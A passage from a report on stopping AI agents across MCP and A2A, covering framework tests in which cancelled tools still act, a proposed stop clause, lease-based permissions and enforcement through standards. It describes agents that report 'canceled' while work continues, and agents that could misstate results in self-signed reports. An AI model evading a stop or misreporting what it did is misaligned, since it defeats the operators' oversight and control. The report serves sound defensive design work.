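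The hotel booking needs a separate cancellation. If the vendor's agent never sends one, it breaks no A2A rule, and the third company goes on reserving rooms in good faith. If it sends one, the third company's agent may reply that the task is already complete, and the vendor's agent doesn't have to pass that reply back. Once the vendor's task is marked "canceled", A2A doesn't let the planning agent send it further messages, so the user's company would have to open a new task to ask about the rooms.

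All four companies could follow the protocols exactly and still leave the user with a paid deposit, a reserved block of rooms and a task marked "canceled". Even a strict duty to stop would leave the deposit paid, because no agent can stop a payment that has already gone through. The user would need a report of what each company had done before it stopped.

### What existing software does

Developers usually build an agent on a framework, a software package that runs the model and its tools. If the framework can't stop a tool, a well-written protocol won't help. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks: LangGraph's Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

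Khan wrote small test programs that used no AI model, so that the results would depend only on the framework. In each program, a tool wrote a log entry at the point where a real tool would send an email or take a payment. Khan decided beforehand that a framework would fail the cancellation test if an entry appeared after it had reported to the caller that the run was cancelled.

None of the six frameworks provided all the guarantees that Khan expected from controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. In every framework where Khan could construct the test, cancellation failed when a tool ran in its own thread (a separate line of execution inside the program), which is a common arrangement. The framework reported the cancellation, but the thread kept running and the tool's action took effect. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, the action took effect even without a separate thread.

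Time limits gave more varied results. Some frameworks reported that time had run out but let the tool finish afterwards. One kept the caller waiting past the deadline, and the action still took effect. Another did not allow a time limit on a tool it could not cancel. Khan takes the last result as a sign that sound behaviour is achievable. That seems right, although it is easier to reject a time limit than to stop a running tool when the limit expires.

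These tests show that the failures can occur and why, but not how often. Khan also collected 13 public incident reports, which corroborate the cancellation failures and a related fault in which a resumed run repeats an action. The tests covered frameworks that developers can run themselves, not closed cloud services, and they did not send cancellations over MCP or A2A. But an agent built on one of these frameworks could receive CancelTask, cancel its own run, and report "canceled" in good faith while one of its tools goes on to take the payment.

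The official software kits for MCP can also report a request as cancelled when the server still goes on to run it. Model Context Protocol documentation for the Ruby kit explains that the calling program gets a "cancelled" error regardless of the order in which messages arrive. If the cancellation arrives before the request, the server may ignore it because it has no record of that request yet. The request can then arrive and run in full, after the calling program has already treated it as cancelled.

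Support for the Tasks extension is recent. According to the development notes for FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, no software kit in any language had a working version yet. The official C# kit now has one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* guide for C#. If either the client or the server doesn't support Tasks, a long job has to run as an ordinary request, and closing the connection cancels it.

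A2A products handle cancellation differently. Agno accepts CancelTask for agents it runs itself but not for remote agents, which is where a developer would need to forward a cancellation to another company. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* describes a command that returns the final state unchanged if the agent has already finished. The A2A specification lists an error for that situation, so a client may have to recognise both responses.

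One community project doesn't cancel anything. Its code, reproduced in Glama's *cancel task*, writes "Cancelling task" to a log and then returns TaskNotCancelableError for any task it has a record of. The error at least correctly indicates to the client that the work hasn't stopped. One project doesn't show how common the practice is.

Passing a conformance test wouldn't show that a server stops work when told to cancel, either. The official Python and TypeScript kits for MCP passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite, but *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found 13 places in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit where the software failed to enforce the specification. Most of these failures concerned the format of data, such as accepting a number outside the permitted range, and the published examples don't involve cancellation. For rules about behaviour, MCPGuard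 looks for breaches of mandatory requirements, typically marked MUST. A server that keeps working after a cancellation departs only from a recommendation, marked SHOULD, so a test of this kind wouldn't count it as a fault.

### How small failures add up

None of these studies measured how often deployed MCP servers and A2A agents stop when told to, so I use an invented figure of 95% to illustrate a long delegation chain. If each receiver has a 95% chance of honouring a stop and forwarding it where necessary, independently of the others, the chance that everything stops is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of receivers.

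The table also shows the results for a success rate of 99%. All the figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Receivers | Everything stops, at 95% each | Everything stops, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking: vendor, payment tool and third company | 3 | 86% | 97% |
| A chain of four agents | 4 | 81% | 96% |
| A tree in which each agent delegates to three more, over three levels | 39 | 14% | 68% |

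The tree has 39 agents, with three at the first level, nine at the second and 27 at the third. At 95% each, a complete stop is unlikely, but on average about 34 agents stop and five carry on. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the five are doing. Five unwanted searches waste a little money, while a single unwanted bank transfer could be serious.

Failures near the top do the most damage. If an agent on the first level ignores the stop, the 12 agents below it never receive it and all 13 keep working, whereas a failure on the lowest level affects only that agent's own work. To stop the whole tree 95% of the time, each agent would have to succeed about 99.87% of the time, which allows roughly one failure in 760 attempts.

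Real failures would be correlated, because many agents run on the same frameworks and would share the same faults. For a given average success rate, this makes a complete stop more likely than the table shows, but it also means more agents would keep running when a stop fails. In the extreme case, where all 39 agents succeed or fail together, the whole tree would stop 95% of the time and every agent would keep running the other 5%.

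## What would an enforceable stop requirement have to contain?

A rule that said only "agents must be stoppable" would be hard to enforce. A vendor could comply by providing a cancel function that usually works, and a customer whose deposit went through despite a cancellation could not show that the vendor had broken the rule. An enforceable rule has to specify who may order a stop, what the order covers, how soon the agent must comply, whom it must tell, what state it must leave the work in, what it must report and who may let the work resume. Each term has to be specific enough for a test to detect when an agent violates it.

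Existing laws and guidelines offer little to copy. *The Law of Stop* surveys 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding stop requirements, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

### Seven clauses and how to test them

| Clause | What it has to settle | A test that an agent could fail |
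|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may order a stop, and how they prove it | Send one order with a forged signature and one copied from an old job; the agent must refuse both |
| Scope | Which work ends and which continues | Give the agent jobs from two customers and stop one; the other job must carry on |
| Deadline | When the agent must stop taking new actions | Connect a dummy payment tool and time the last payment request |
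| Forwarding | Which agents and tools must receive the order | Let the agent delegate to a dummy agent and check that the order arrives |
| Safe state | Which half-finished steps the agent must complete or reverse | Send the order between two linked steps |
| Report | What the agent must disclose afterwards | Compare the report with the dummy tool's own log |
| Resumption | Who may let the work start again | Restart the agent's software; the job must stay stopped |

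A rule on who may order a stop has to guard against false orders as well as ignored ones. *The Law of Stop* gives the example of an escalator's stop button, which anyone may press. That works because the danger is easy to see, but a needless press can still injure riders. If anyone could stop a vendor's agent, a competitor could shut down the vendor's business, so a stop order needs a digital signature.

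In the booking example, the third company has never dealt with the user's company and would not recognise its signature. The original request could include a public key, which lets anyone check signatures made with the matching secret key. Each agent would copy the public key into the work it delegates. The third company could then verify a stop order without knowing who the user's company is, and using a new key for each job would make that company harder to identify.

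The scope of a stop is difficult to define when one agent serves several customers. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* considers a remote agent that holds separate authority from two customers. Shutting the agent down when one customer withdraws would destroy legitimate work, but letting it continue unchanged could let the withdrawn job carry on under the other customer's name. The paper proposes letting a piece of work continue only if a second, independent authorisation already covers it and the agent records the switch. *VERA* (2026) addresses the similar problem of revoking a single delegation between companies without removing authority that an agent holds by another route.

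The deadline should apply to actions, because an agent may need to keep running to clean up and write its report. Khan's cancellation test already works this way, since a framework fails if an action takes effect after the reported stop. A protocol could adopt that test and add a time limit, so that an agent could not keep acting and still comply by delaying its reply.

An immediate halt can also do harm. If the vendor's agent is moving a guest to another hotel and stops after cancelling the old room but before booking the new one, the guest has nowhere to sleep. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which steps belong together, so that the agent can finish them before stopping. A vendor could exploit this exception by treating an entire booking as one step, so it should have to publish its list of grouped steps before accepting work.

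Who may restart the work depends on why it stopped. A user who cancelled a trip can change their mind. After a dangerous fault, whoever ordered the stop might want evidence of a repair before work resumes. *The Law of Stop* describes such a case from June 2026, when a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic restored access in stages, after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated method of bypassing its safeguards.

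### A sample clause

A first draft for A2A might read as follows. In it, "outside action" means a payment, a booking, a message or a change to someone else's data. The time limits are only examples.

> A stop order is valid if it identifies the job and carries a signature that matches the stop key in the original request. An agent that receives a valid order MUST forward it within 2 seconds to every agent and tool that holds unfinished work for the job. After 10 seconds the agent MUST NOT begin any outside action for the job, except to complete or reverse a step on its published safe-stop list. Within 60 seconds it MUST send a signed report of the actions it completed, the actions it reversed and any work whose state it does not know, and it MUST correct the report if it learns more. It MUST NOT resume the job without a release signed with the same key. The order does not affect other customers'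 jobs.

Under the current A2A Protocol specification, an agent that tries to cancel, fails and never mentions the deposit has complied. The same agent would breach the sample clause if it began a payment after the tenth second, failed to tell the third company or left the deposit out of its report. An agent whose payment has already gone through can still comply with the clause by reporting it.

The forwarding limit can also be used to calculate a deadline for the whole chain. If each agent takes the full 2 seconds to forward the order, the fourth agent receives it 6 seconds after the first and has to stop new actions by the sixteenth second. Network delays would add to these times.

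Developers could reasonably object that no single deadline suits both a travel agent and a factory robot. The protocol could instead require each agent to publish its own limits on its agent card. A vendor might publish a limit of a week, but its customers would know that before sending it work. The report also raises the objection that vendors may not want to reveal their suppliers. The clause above avoids this by requiring a list of actions without the names of the companies that carried them out.

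### What no wording can secure

Even if a rule requires the vendor's agent to send a report, the user's company can't tell from a missing report whether the agent has stopped, crashed, lost its connection or carried on working. A protocol can define silence as a failure to comply, which would help in a later dispute, but it would be unsafe to treat silence as proof that the work has ended.

A stop order also cannot undo a completed action. A payment provider can refund a deposit, but nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it. For irreversible actions, the useful safeguard is approval beforehand.

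The third limit comes from A2A's treatment of agents as opaque. A signature on the vendor's report would prove who sent it but not that it was true. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for MCP and A2A, the agent that did the work signs its own completion record by default, so a dishonest agent can misstate its results or costs without the cryptography revealing it. The payment provider's records could confirm the deposit, but they wouldn't show whether the vendor had left a supplier out of the report.

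*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* states this limit as a theorem. If one system in the chain can neither list all its outstanding work nor enforce a barrier against further actions, no outside observer can always determine correctly whether the job has stopped. The paper therefore allows three verdicts, "stopped", "not stopped" and "cannot tell", and a timeout never changes "cannot tell" to "stopped".

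The paper also tests where a stop has to be enforced. In its experiments, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the receiving system accepted the action. It also accepted it after the controller had withdrawn the job's authority at the source, because the worker had scheduled the action beforehand. The receiving system refused the action only when it had set up its own barrier against work under the withdrawn authority.

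For the booking, this suggests also requiring the payment provider to refuse new charges for a stopped job. That requirement doesn't rely on the vendor's agent being honest or working properly. But the provider would need to receive the stop order and know which job each charge belongs to.

### Permissions that expire unless renewed

All the rules so far depend on a message arriving. The alternative is to give an agent permission for a short period and renew it for as long as the work should continue. To stop the agent, the origin (the person or system that started the job) needs only to let the permission run out. Engineers have long used this method, called a lease, to decide which computer in a group may act.

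*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies it to agents. A parent agent regularly signs a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still active. Its sub-agents must present a recent heartbeat whenever they use a service. The service checks the signature with a stored key and judges the heartbeat's age by its own clock, so it doesn't have to contact anyone else.

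After a parent stops, its sub-agents can keep using services for at most the sum of the maximum heartbeat age, the interval between heartbeats and any clock error. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the limit is 40 seconds if the clocks agree. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. By comparison, an ordinary access token can remain valid for an hour.

In a longer chain, the limit depends on who renews each permission. Suppose every permission lasts 60 seconds and each agent renews the permission of the next one down. After the origin's last renewal, the first agent's permission lasts 60 seconds. Just before it runs out, the first agent can renew the second agent's permission for another 60. The second can do the same for the third, and the third for the fourth, so the fourth agent may run for up to 240 seconds after the origin's last renewal.

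If the origin has to sign every permission afresh, the limit is 60 seconds at any depth, because no valid permission can be newer than the origin's last signature. The origin could sign one renewal for the whole job and let the agents pass copies down, so it wouldn't have to contact each agent directly. A rule barring agents from granting permissions that outlast their own would also keep the limit at 60 seconds.

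Any step that cannot be interrupted adds to these figures, and clock errors can add more. For example, if an agent starts a 20-second bank transfer just before its permission expires, the limits become 260 and 80 seconds.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that a 60-second delay in revoking access allows about 6,000 unauthorised calls, or 100 a second. At that rate, a 240-second delay would allow 24,000. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting how many operations a permission allows as well as how long it lasts. An agent permitted to make only one deposit then can't make a second, even if the revocation arrives late.

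Expiry can stop agents wrongly when the network fails, because a service can't distinguish a parent that has stopped from one whose heartbeats aren't getting through. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents on a network that lost 10% of heartbeats. Services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts when heartbeats stayed valid for 30 seconds and 1.11% when they stayed valid for 10, so stopping agents faster also meant more false stops. These figures cover scattered losses. If the origin instead went offline for two minutes under the 60-second rule with fresh signatures, every agent working for it would lose permission, including those halfway through a legitimate booking. An attacker who could disconnect the origin could cause the same stoppage.

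Like revocation, this method can't stop the vendor from paying the deposit from its own account. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) notes that Deochake's limit rests on assumptions about timing and keys. Someone who stole a parent's signing key could keep producing heartbeats. Deochake reports that 49 agents on four levels lost access within the limit, but the published check covers only the immediate parent's heartbeat, so an agent in the middle could keep its sub-agents authorised if it kept sending heartbeats after it stopped receiving its own parent's.

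### Published designs for halting and revocation

The IETF's *agent-trust-auth-framework* (2026) notes that agent systems lack a shared basis for delegation, revocation and auditing across organisations. Several recent proposals try to provide parts of that basis.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) comes closest to the booking example. A user gives a coordinating agent a signed token with a travel budget. The coordinator issues narrower tokens to agents that book flights and hotels. The user can stop everything by revoking the coordinator's token, because a booking service that traces a hotel agent's token back to the user will find the revoked token and refuse the request.

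The service has to go online to find that break. Subramanian and Sengupta warn that revoking a token that services check entirely offline is "extremely hard or even impossible". They suggest three remedies:

- Tokens could last about five minutes, so agents would have to keep renewing them.
- Services could check every token back to the user, which takes longer as the chain gets deeper.
- Services could consult a published cryptographic summary of the valid tokens, which is harder to build and manage.

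The contractual kill switch in *Law at the Speed of AI* is based on a design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Each company runs a checkpoint that allows or refuses its agent's actions. When an event named in the contract occurs, such as a breach or an instruction from the responsible person, the system sends a revocation of the agent's credential to the agent's own checkpoint, then to the checkpoints of the companies it deals with, which refuse further dealings under that credential. A company that never receives the revocation stops accepting the credential when it expires, so the expiry date sets the longest possible delay.

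The architecture covers several of the seven clauses. The contract sets out who may revoke authority and on what grounds, and it can narrow an agent's powers where stopping the agent completely would cause heavy losses. The system also records when the authority ended and when the activity stopped, so the parties can measure the gap. But the contract may include notice periods or time to fix a breach, which must run before the revocation takes effect, so an emergency would need an exception. The paper leaves the exact message formats to later standards work and lists empirical validation as an open question.

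Khan built SoundGate, a program outside the agent framework that must approve every action before it takes effect. After a run is cancelled, SoundGate rejects any further actions from it. It blocked every violation that Khan had measured in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write. It works only if the agent cannot bypass it.

Other proposals are internet-drafts, working documents that lapse after about six months unless someone renews them. *AIGCSEP* (Howlett, 2026) proposes an emergency stop that authorised parties could use within their jurisdiction, and includes a worked example of terminating a single agent. *AIGA* (Aylward, 2026) has a section on a kill switch and emergency shutdown. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) would check each proposed action against current budgets, approvals and a kill switch.

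| Proposal | How it stops an agent | Built or tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Khan's SoundGate | An external gate refuses actions after a cancellation | Built, tested with six frameworks and available to install |
| *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* | Receiving systems refuse work under withdrawn authority | Built; all 17 test cases gave the expected result, using harmless records and no network |
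| Deochake | Permission lapses without a recent heartbeat | Built in two programming languages and tested with agents running GPT-4o-mini |
| *AIP* | Tokens expire in under an hour | Built and tested on one machine; the first version has no way to revoke a token early |
| Subramanian and Sengupta | Services find that the user has revoked the original token | Proposal with no test results |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | Companies' checkpoints refuse revoked credentials | Design; validation still to come |
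| Howlett | Authorised parties send an emergency stop | Draft that expires on 10 December 2026 |
| Aylward | Kill switch | Draft with an expiry date of 30 July 2026 |
| Saha | A check before each action | Draft that expires on 21 February 2027 |

The tested designs suggest that the individual parts are practical, but none of the reported tests involved separate companies that each run their own agents and decide whether to accept a stop order. That is the situation in the booking example, and it would be the most useful one to test next.

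### Adding a stop rule as an extension

Both protocols let developers try a rule like the sample clause as an optional extension before anyone asks for a change to the core. In MCP, the extension would start as an experiment attached to a working group or interest group. Its maintainers could change anything at this stage, which would help while they worked out deadlines and report formats.

According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, the next stage, Beta, requires a formal proposal and a working version in one of the official software kits. To become Stable, the extension needs a conformance test and two independent implementations that work together, one for clients and one for servers. A separate proposal could move it from either stage into the core. Unless it joins the core, developers have to switch it on themselves, and the software kits don't have to support it. Model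 Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP Extensions* (2026) encourages developers to implement official extensions "when possible".

An optional extension can still have some force. The Model Context Protocol draft specification says that if only one side supports an extension, that side MUST either fall back to the core rules or reject the request. A payment provider could therefore reject requests from clients that lack the stop extension. A client can also ask a server which extensions it supports and use a different server if stopping isn't among them.

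A2A lets an agent announce such a condition in advance by marking an extension as required on its agent card. Under A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A*, the agent should then reject any client that doesn't follow the extension's rules. The third company could use this to require a stop key in every request. The same guidance advises developers to reserve the mark for extensions fundamental to an agent's function and security, which a stop rule arguably is. An extension can also add a new operation, so a stop order could have its own message alongside CancelTask.

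The mark binds clients, but the sample clause mainly places duties on the agent doing the work. If the planning agent requests the stop extension from a vendor's agent that doesn't support it, that agent can ignore the request and make the booking under the ordinary rules. To prevent this, the user's company would have to read the agent card first and withhold work from any agent that doesn't list the extension.

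## How can a standards body make implementers comply?

Even if both protocols adopted the sample stop clause word for word, a vendor could still ship an agent that ignores it, and nobody at MCP, A2A or AAIF could fine the vendor or switch the agent off. They couldn't enforce the clause through the licence either. The Model Context Protocol governance rules put the project's code and specification under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the material, whether or not the result follows the specification.

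A standards body therefore has to rely on indirect pressure. It can test software, control the use of a name, certify products and write the free software that most developers start from. It can also give buyers precise requirements to ask for.

### Conformance tests

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) policy, the conformance test for a change to the core rules comes with a file that lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, each with the check that covers it or a reason for leaving it out. A MAY needs no entry. Breaking a MUST counts as a failure, while breaking a SHOULD produces only a warning. Carleton (2026), who leads this work, describes the July 2026 version as the first release to require such tests. In a September talk, Carleton also introduced a hosted service that companies can use to test clients and servers they have already deployed.

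Under the current wording, these tests could do little to enforce stopping. A server that keeps working on a cancelled ordinary request would get only a warning, and one running a long job under the Tasks extension can pass by sending an empty acknowledgement.

Changing the duty to a MUST would only partly solve this. The policy covers behaviour that another program can observe, such as messages, connections and the exit code of a local process, but exempts "implementation internals". A rule that a server MUST end all work on a request is largely about internals, so the proposal's sponsor could accept a file that excludes it from testing. The rule would then become final with its main requirement untested.

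Testing whether an agent has stopped is difficult because a reply of "canceled" doesn't prove that the work behind it has ended. A dummy payment tool can catch an agent that pays after the deadline. But an agent that makes no payment may still have a job scheduled to run after the test ends, a worker writing to the vendor's own database, or a subcontractor the tester doesn't know about. The AI model may also choose different steps next time, and the vendor's live system may differ from the copy it submitted for testing.

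Drafters can reduce this problem by writing the rule to require visible acts as far as possible, as the sample clause does. Testing the forwarding rule would require a program that acts as both the agent's customer and its supplier. If MCP's test framework can't yet do that, under the policy the file should link to an open issue about the gap, so the omission would at least be public.

The tests also have to include invalid and unexpected messages. Sun and colleagues explain that the official suite missed the faults they found in two MCP software kits because it mainly sends valid messages to a running server and checks the replies. A test client built on the same kit may even block the invalid message that would expose the fault. A stop test limited to valid, well-timed cancellations would have the same weakness, so it should also cancel halfway through a payment, cancel twice, and send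 the cancellation before the request it refers to.

A2A also has testing tools. Google Cloud mentions a Technology Compatibility Kit and an inspector, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists an interoperability specification and expanded testing among the project's plans. But a company can publish an agent card without using these tools. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 22,341 web hosts and found 65 providers with a card. Only 10 cards passed every structural check, and 41 failed a basic check.

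That count is rough, because Lane treats the field name `supportedInterfaces` as an error although version 1.0 of A2A uses it. Some of the 41 may have been following the newer rules. It is harder to dispute that 15 of the 65 providers still kept their card at an old address where a current client won't look. Lane blames the lack of feedback to tell publishers whether their cards work. If companies get the address of a public file wrong without noticing, they could easily do the same with a rarely used stop function.

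### The name and the certificate

The Apache licence gives no general right to use a project's trademarks, so a project can set conditions on the use of its name that it can't set on the use of its code. MCP's governance rules refer users to trademark guidelines kept by LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that MCP belongs to. MCP could create a mark for products that pass a stop test and withdraw it from those that later fail.

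The mark would give vendors a reason to comply only if customers looked for it, though. Trademark law generally allows a company without the mark to say truthfully that its product works with MCP, and the vendor of an agent that runs in the background may not advertise the protocol at all.

No published rule of MCP, A2A or AAIF requires implementers to pass a test to use a protocol's name. The closest thing is a grading system for MCP's official software development kits (SDKs). *SDKs Tiering System* (Harper and Weinberger, 2025) proposed it because developers had no standard way of knowing which kits supported which features. A Tier 1 kit must pass every applicable required test, and a Tier 2 kit 80% of them. Under Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, the group in charge may downgrade a Tier 1 kit if any test fails continuously for four weeks.

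The penalty for failing checks is mild. In August 2026 an audit left the official PHP kit in Tier 3, the lowest. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that the kit passed all 67 server checks but only 10 of 50 client checks, mostly because of problems with authorisation. Its maintainers publish the list of failures, and developers can still use the kit. This is a sensible way to treat volunteers, but it wouldn't prevent a company from releasing an agent that can't stop.

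The grading system would also fail to enforce a stop rule in two ways. It grades only the kits, so a company can use a Tier 1 kit to build a server that never stops. And no tier requires extensions, including Tasks, so a kit can reach Tier 1 without supporting `tasks/cancel`, and the same would be true of an optional stop extension. Even if the stop rule were in the core, failing a test for it wouldn't affect a kit's tier while the maintainers had that test labelled as disputed.

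The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) doesn't fill these gaps. In *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF*, it asks new projects for good adoption, sound governance and a realistic plan for the next 6 to 12 months. The document doesn't describe any certification for the companies that implement those projects.

If the foundation started certifying agents, it would have to account for how often they change. A vendor could connect a different payment tool the day after its agent passed a stop test. A useful certificate would name the tested version, expire after a fixed period and lapse early if a customer showed that the agent had ignored a stop order.

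### Defaults in the software kits

Most developers don't write protocol code themselves. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 81.1% used an official software development kit to communicate with MCP servers. The figure may differ for closed commercial products, but it suggests that the people who write a few kits make choices for much of the ecosystem.

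A standards body would ask the least of implementers by building compliance into a software development kit. The kit could record which outgoing calls belong to each incoming request. When a cancellation arrived, it could cancel those calls automatically and wait to report "canceled" until every tool started for that request had stopped running. The vendor's software would then forward cancellations and report them more accurately, even if its developers had never read the rule.

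Sun and colleagues found evidence that such choices spread. They sent malformed data to 32 public MCP servers from providers including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted two invalid web addresses that the official TypeScript kit also accepts. A good default should spread the same way.

However, developers can override a default. When Sun and colleagues put an invalid address in a request for data instead, 15 of the 21 servers able to handle the request rejected it, which suggests that some developers had added their own checks. Others could just as easily turn off automatic forwarding. Khan's tests of agent frameworks also showed that a kit can't always stop a tool that runs in its own thread. And since the Model Context Protocol guidelines don't require kits to support a new rule, anyone proposing one would have to persuade each kit's maintainers separately.

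### Buyers

A customer can refuse to pay a vendor that doesn't comply, a power no standards body has. The user's company could require the travel vendor to support the stop rule, show a recent test result and put the same terms in contracts with the vendor's own suppliers. The last condition matters because the user's company has no contract with the third company that books the hotel.

Large buyers are more likely to succeed with this than small ones, who usually have to accept a vendor's standard terms. The law firm Pillsbury expects that US government standards for agents may influence procurement requirements and financial supervision. The FedScoop opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* urges federal agencies to consider how quickly they can revoke an agent's authority. If a stop rule were published with a public test, large buyers could copy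 it into their contracts.

| Means of pressure | What exists now | What a stop rule would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | An official suite for MCP; a compatibility kit for A2A | Tests that interrupt real work and check forwarding |
| Name | Trademark guidelines for MCP | A mark that depends on passing a stop test |
| Certification | Tiers for MCP's official kits | A scheme for deployed servers and agents |
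| Defaults | Official kits for both protocols | Automatic forwarding and accurate reporting |
| Buyers | Separate contracts | A standard term that also binds suppliers |

### Would a formal standards body have more power?

Moving the stop rule to an older, more formal standards body would give it more standing but make it little easier to enforce. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, explained in its 2004 mission statement that calling something a standard does not mean the IETF will try to police its use.

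Anyone can post an internet-draft to the IETF. A working group may adopt it, and after review and approval it can become a published standard. The emergency-stop and kill-switch drafts by Howlett, Aylward and Saha are individuals' proposals that no working group has adopted, so a vendor that ignored all three would not be departing from any IETF standard.

Other IETF work has already reached MCP. According to the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, the IETF's OAuth working group proposed a way for one service to vouch for a user to another, and MCP then adopted it as an extension for companies that want central control over access. An employer that manages access in one place can also withdraw it there, although permissions already issued may last until they expire. The foundation planned a public event at which different companies' clients and servers would have to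 work together using this extension. A stop rule could take the same route, starting in a working group that security engineers already trust.

A community group on agent protocols started work in 2025 at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many web standards. Anyone can join such a group, and its reports are not W3C standards.

At the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC), national delegations vote on each text. ISO and IEC's 2024 specification on the controllability of AI systems, TS 8200, covers how an operator observes a system's state and takes over control, but it contains no stop message for MCP or A2A. ISO leaves product certification to outside auditors, and a certificate matters only if customers or regulators ask for it. European law can give some standards more weight.

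The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, but most of its guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, commits it to supporting industry-led standards, open-source agent protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST therefore plans to help projects like MCP and A2A but hasn't proposed to take control of their rules.

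NIST's work on identity comes closest to addressing revocation. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project is considering MCP but leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, at least for now. In the booking example, that could exclude the agent run by a company the user doesn't know, which is the one the user most needs to reach.

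After more than 600 responses arrived, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they include giving an agent only minimal, temporary and revocable access, and keeping a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. The project will end with a voluntary practice guide that includes worked examples.

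NIST also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the NSA and CISA, two US security agencies, on 16 October. It recommends that organisations build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". The document refers to AI as "super intelligence" (SI), a term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the document also calls for shutdown policies that apply when monitoring fails, and for a check that the shutdown mechanisms work before anyone restarts the agents.

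These are sound requirements for a halt hook, and the last resembles the resumption clause in a stop rule. But the practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. They cover how an operator stops its own agents, but don't define a message that one company could send to stop another's. More may follow, since MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents. Participants in a NIST workshop had warned that such failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

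NIST's standards become powerful when someone else makes them compulsory. For example, US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data must use modules validated against NIST's FIPS 140 standard, so vendors that want those agencies as customers pay for laboratory tests. Federal purchasing could give a stop standard the same force, but nobody has yet written one for agents that work across companies.

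A document's title is a poor guide to whether implementers have to comply with it. AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026) defines a mechanism for terminating agents immediately, but it is version 0.1 of a draft that a single project published on its own website.

### Certified Kubernetes: a name worth having

The Linux Foundation already has a successful conformance programme, for Kubernetes, which is open-source software for running applications across many computers. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation, hosts Kubernetes, and many companies sell their own versions. By 2017 customers had reason to worry that an application built for one version would fail on another.

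The foundation launched Certified Kubernetes that November with 32 certified products. To take part, a vendor runs a public set of tests on its product, submits the results and accepts the programme's terms. The foundation reviews the submission, and a vendor that passes may display the certification mark and use "Kubernetes" in the product's name. The vendor must keep up with new releases and recertify at least once a year. Any customer can run the same tests to check the result.

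The large cloud providers all joined, and the list grew to around a hundred products. No law required them to join, but customers wanted Kubernetes by name, so a provider that couldn't use the name would have been at a disadvantage.

AAIF could copy much of the Kubernetes compliance system. It has the same parent organisation, MCP already has a test suite, and LF Projects already has trademark rules. But a stop rule would be harder to enforce, for two reasons. A Kubernetes test can request three copies of a program and count them, while a stop test has to detect any work still running after the stop. Kubernetes vendors also gained customers by being compatible with one another. A vendor that adds a reliable stop takes on costs, and its customers may not notice the benefit until something goes wrong.

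### Web certificates: strict with issuers, lenient with failed checks

Web browsers enforce a rule that is much closer to a stop order. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate from a company called a certificate authority. If a thief steals the site's secret key, the authority has to revoke the certificate so that the thief can't impersonate the site.

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on the rules in a joint forum. An authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours in the most serious cases, such as a stolen key, and within five days in most others. The forum can't punish anyone, but each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities its browser trusts. An authority that is dropped from the major lists can sell almost nothing to public websites.

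In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established certificate authority, after a series of failures that included late revocations. Mozilla made a similar decision for Firefox. Entrust later sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

Strict deadlines can hurt bystanders. In July 2024, after another authority, DigiCert, discovered that it had checked the ownership of some websites incorrectly, it had 24 hours to revoke more than 80,000 certificates. One customer obtained a temporary court order against the revocation, and DigiCert gave some customers, including operators of critical infrastructure, a few more days. A deadline for stopping agents would probably prompt similar requests for delay from hospitals and banks.

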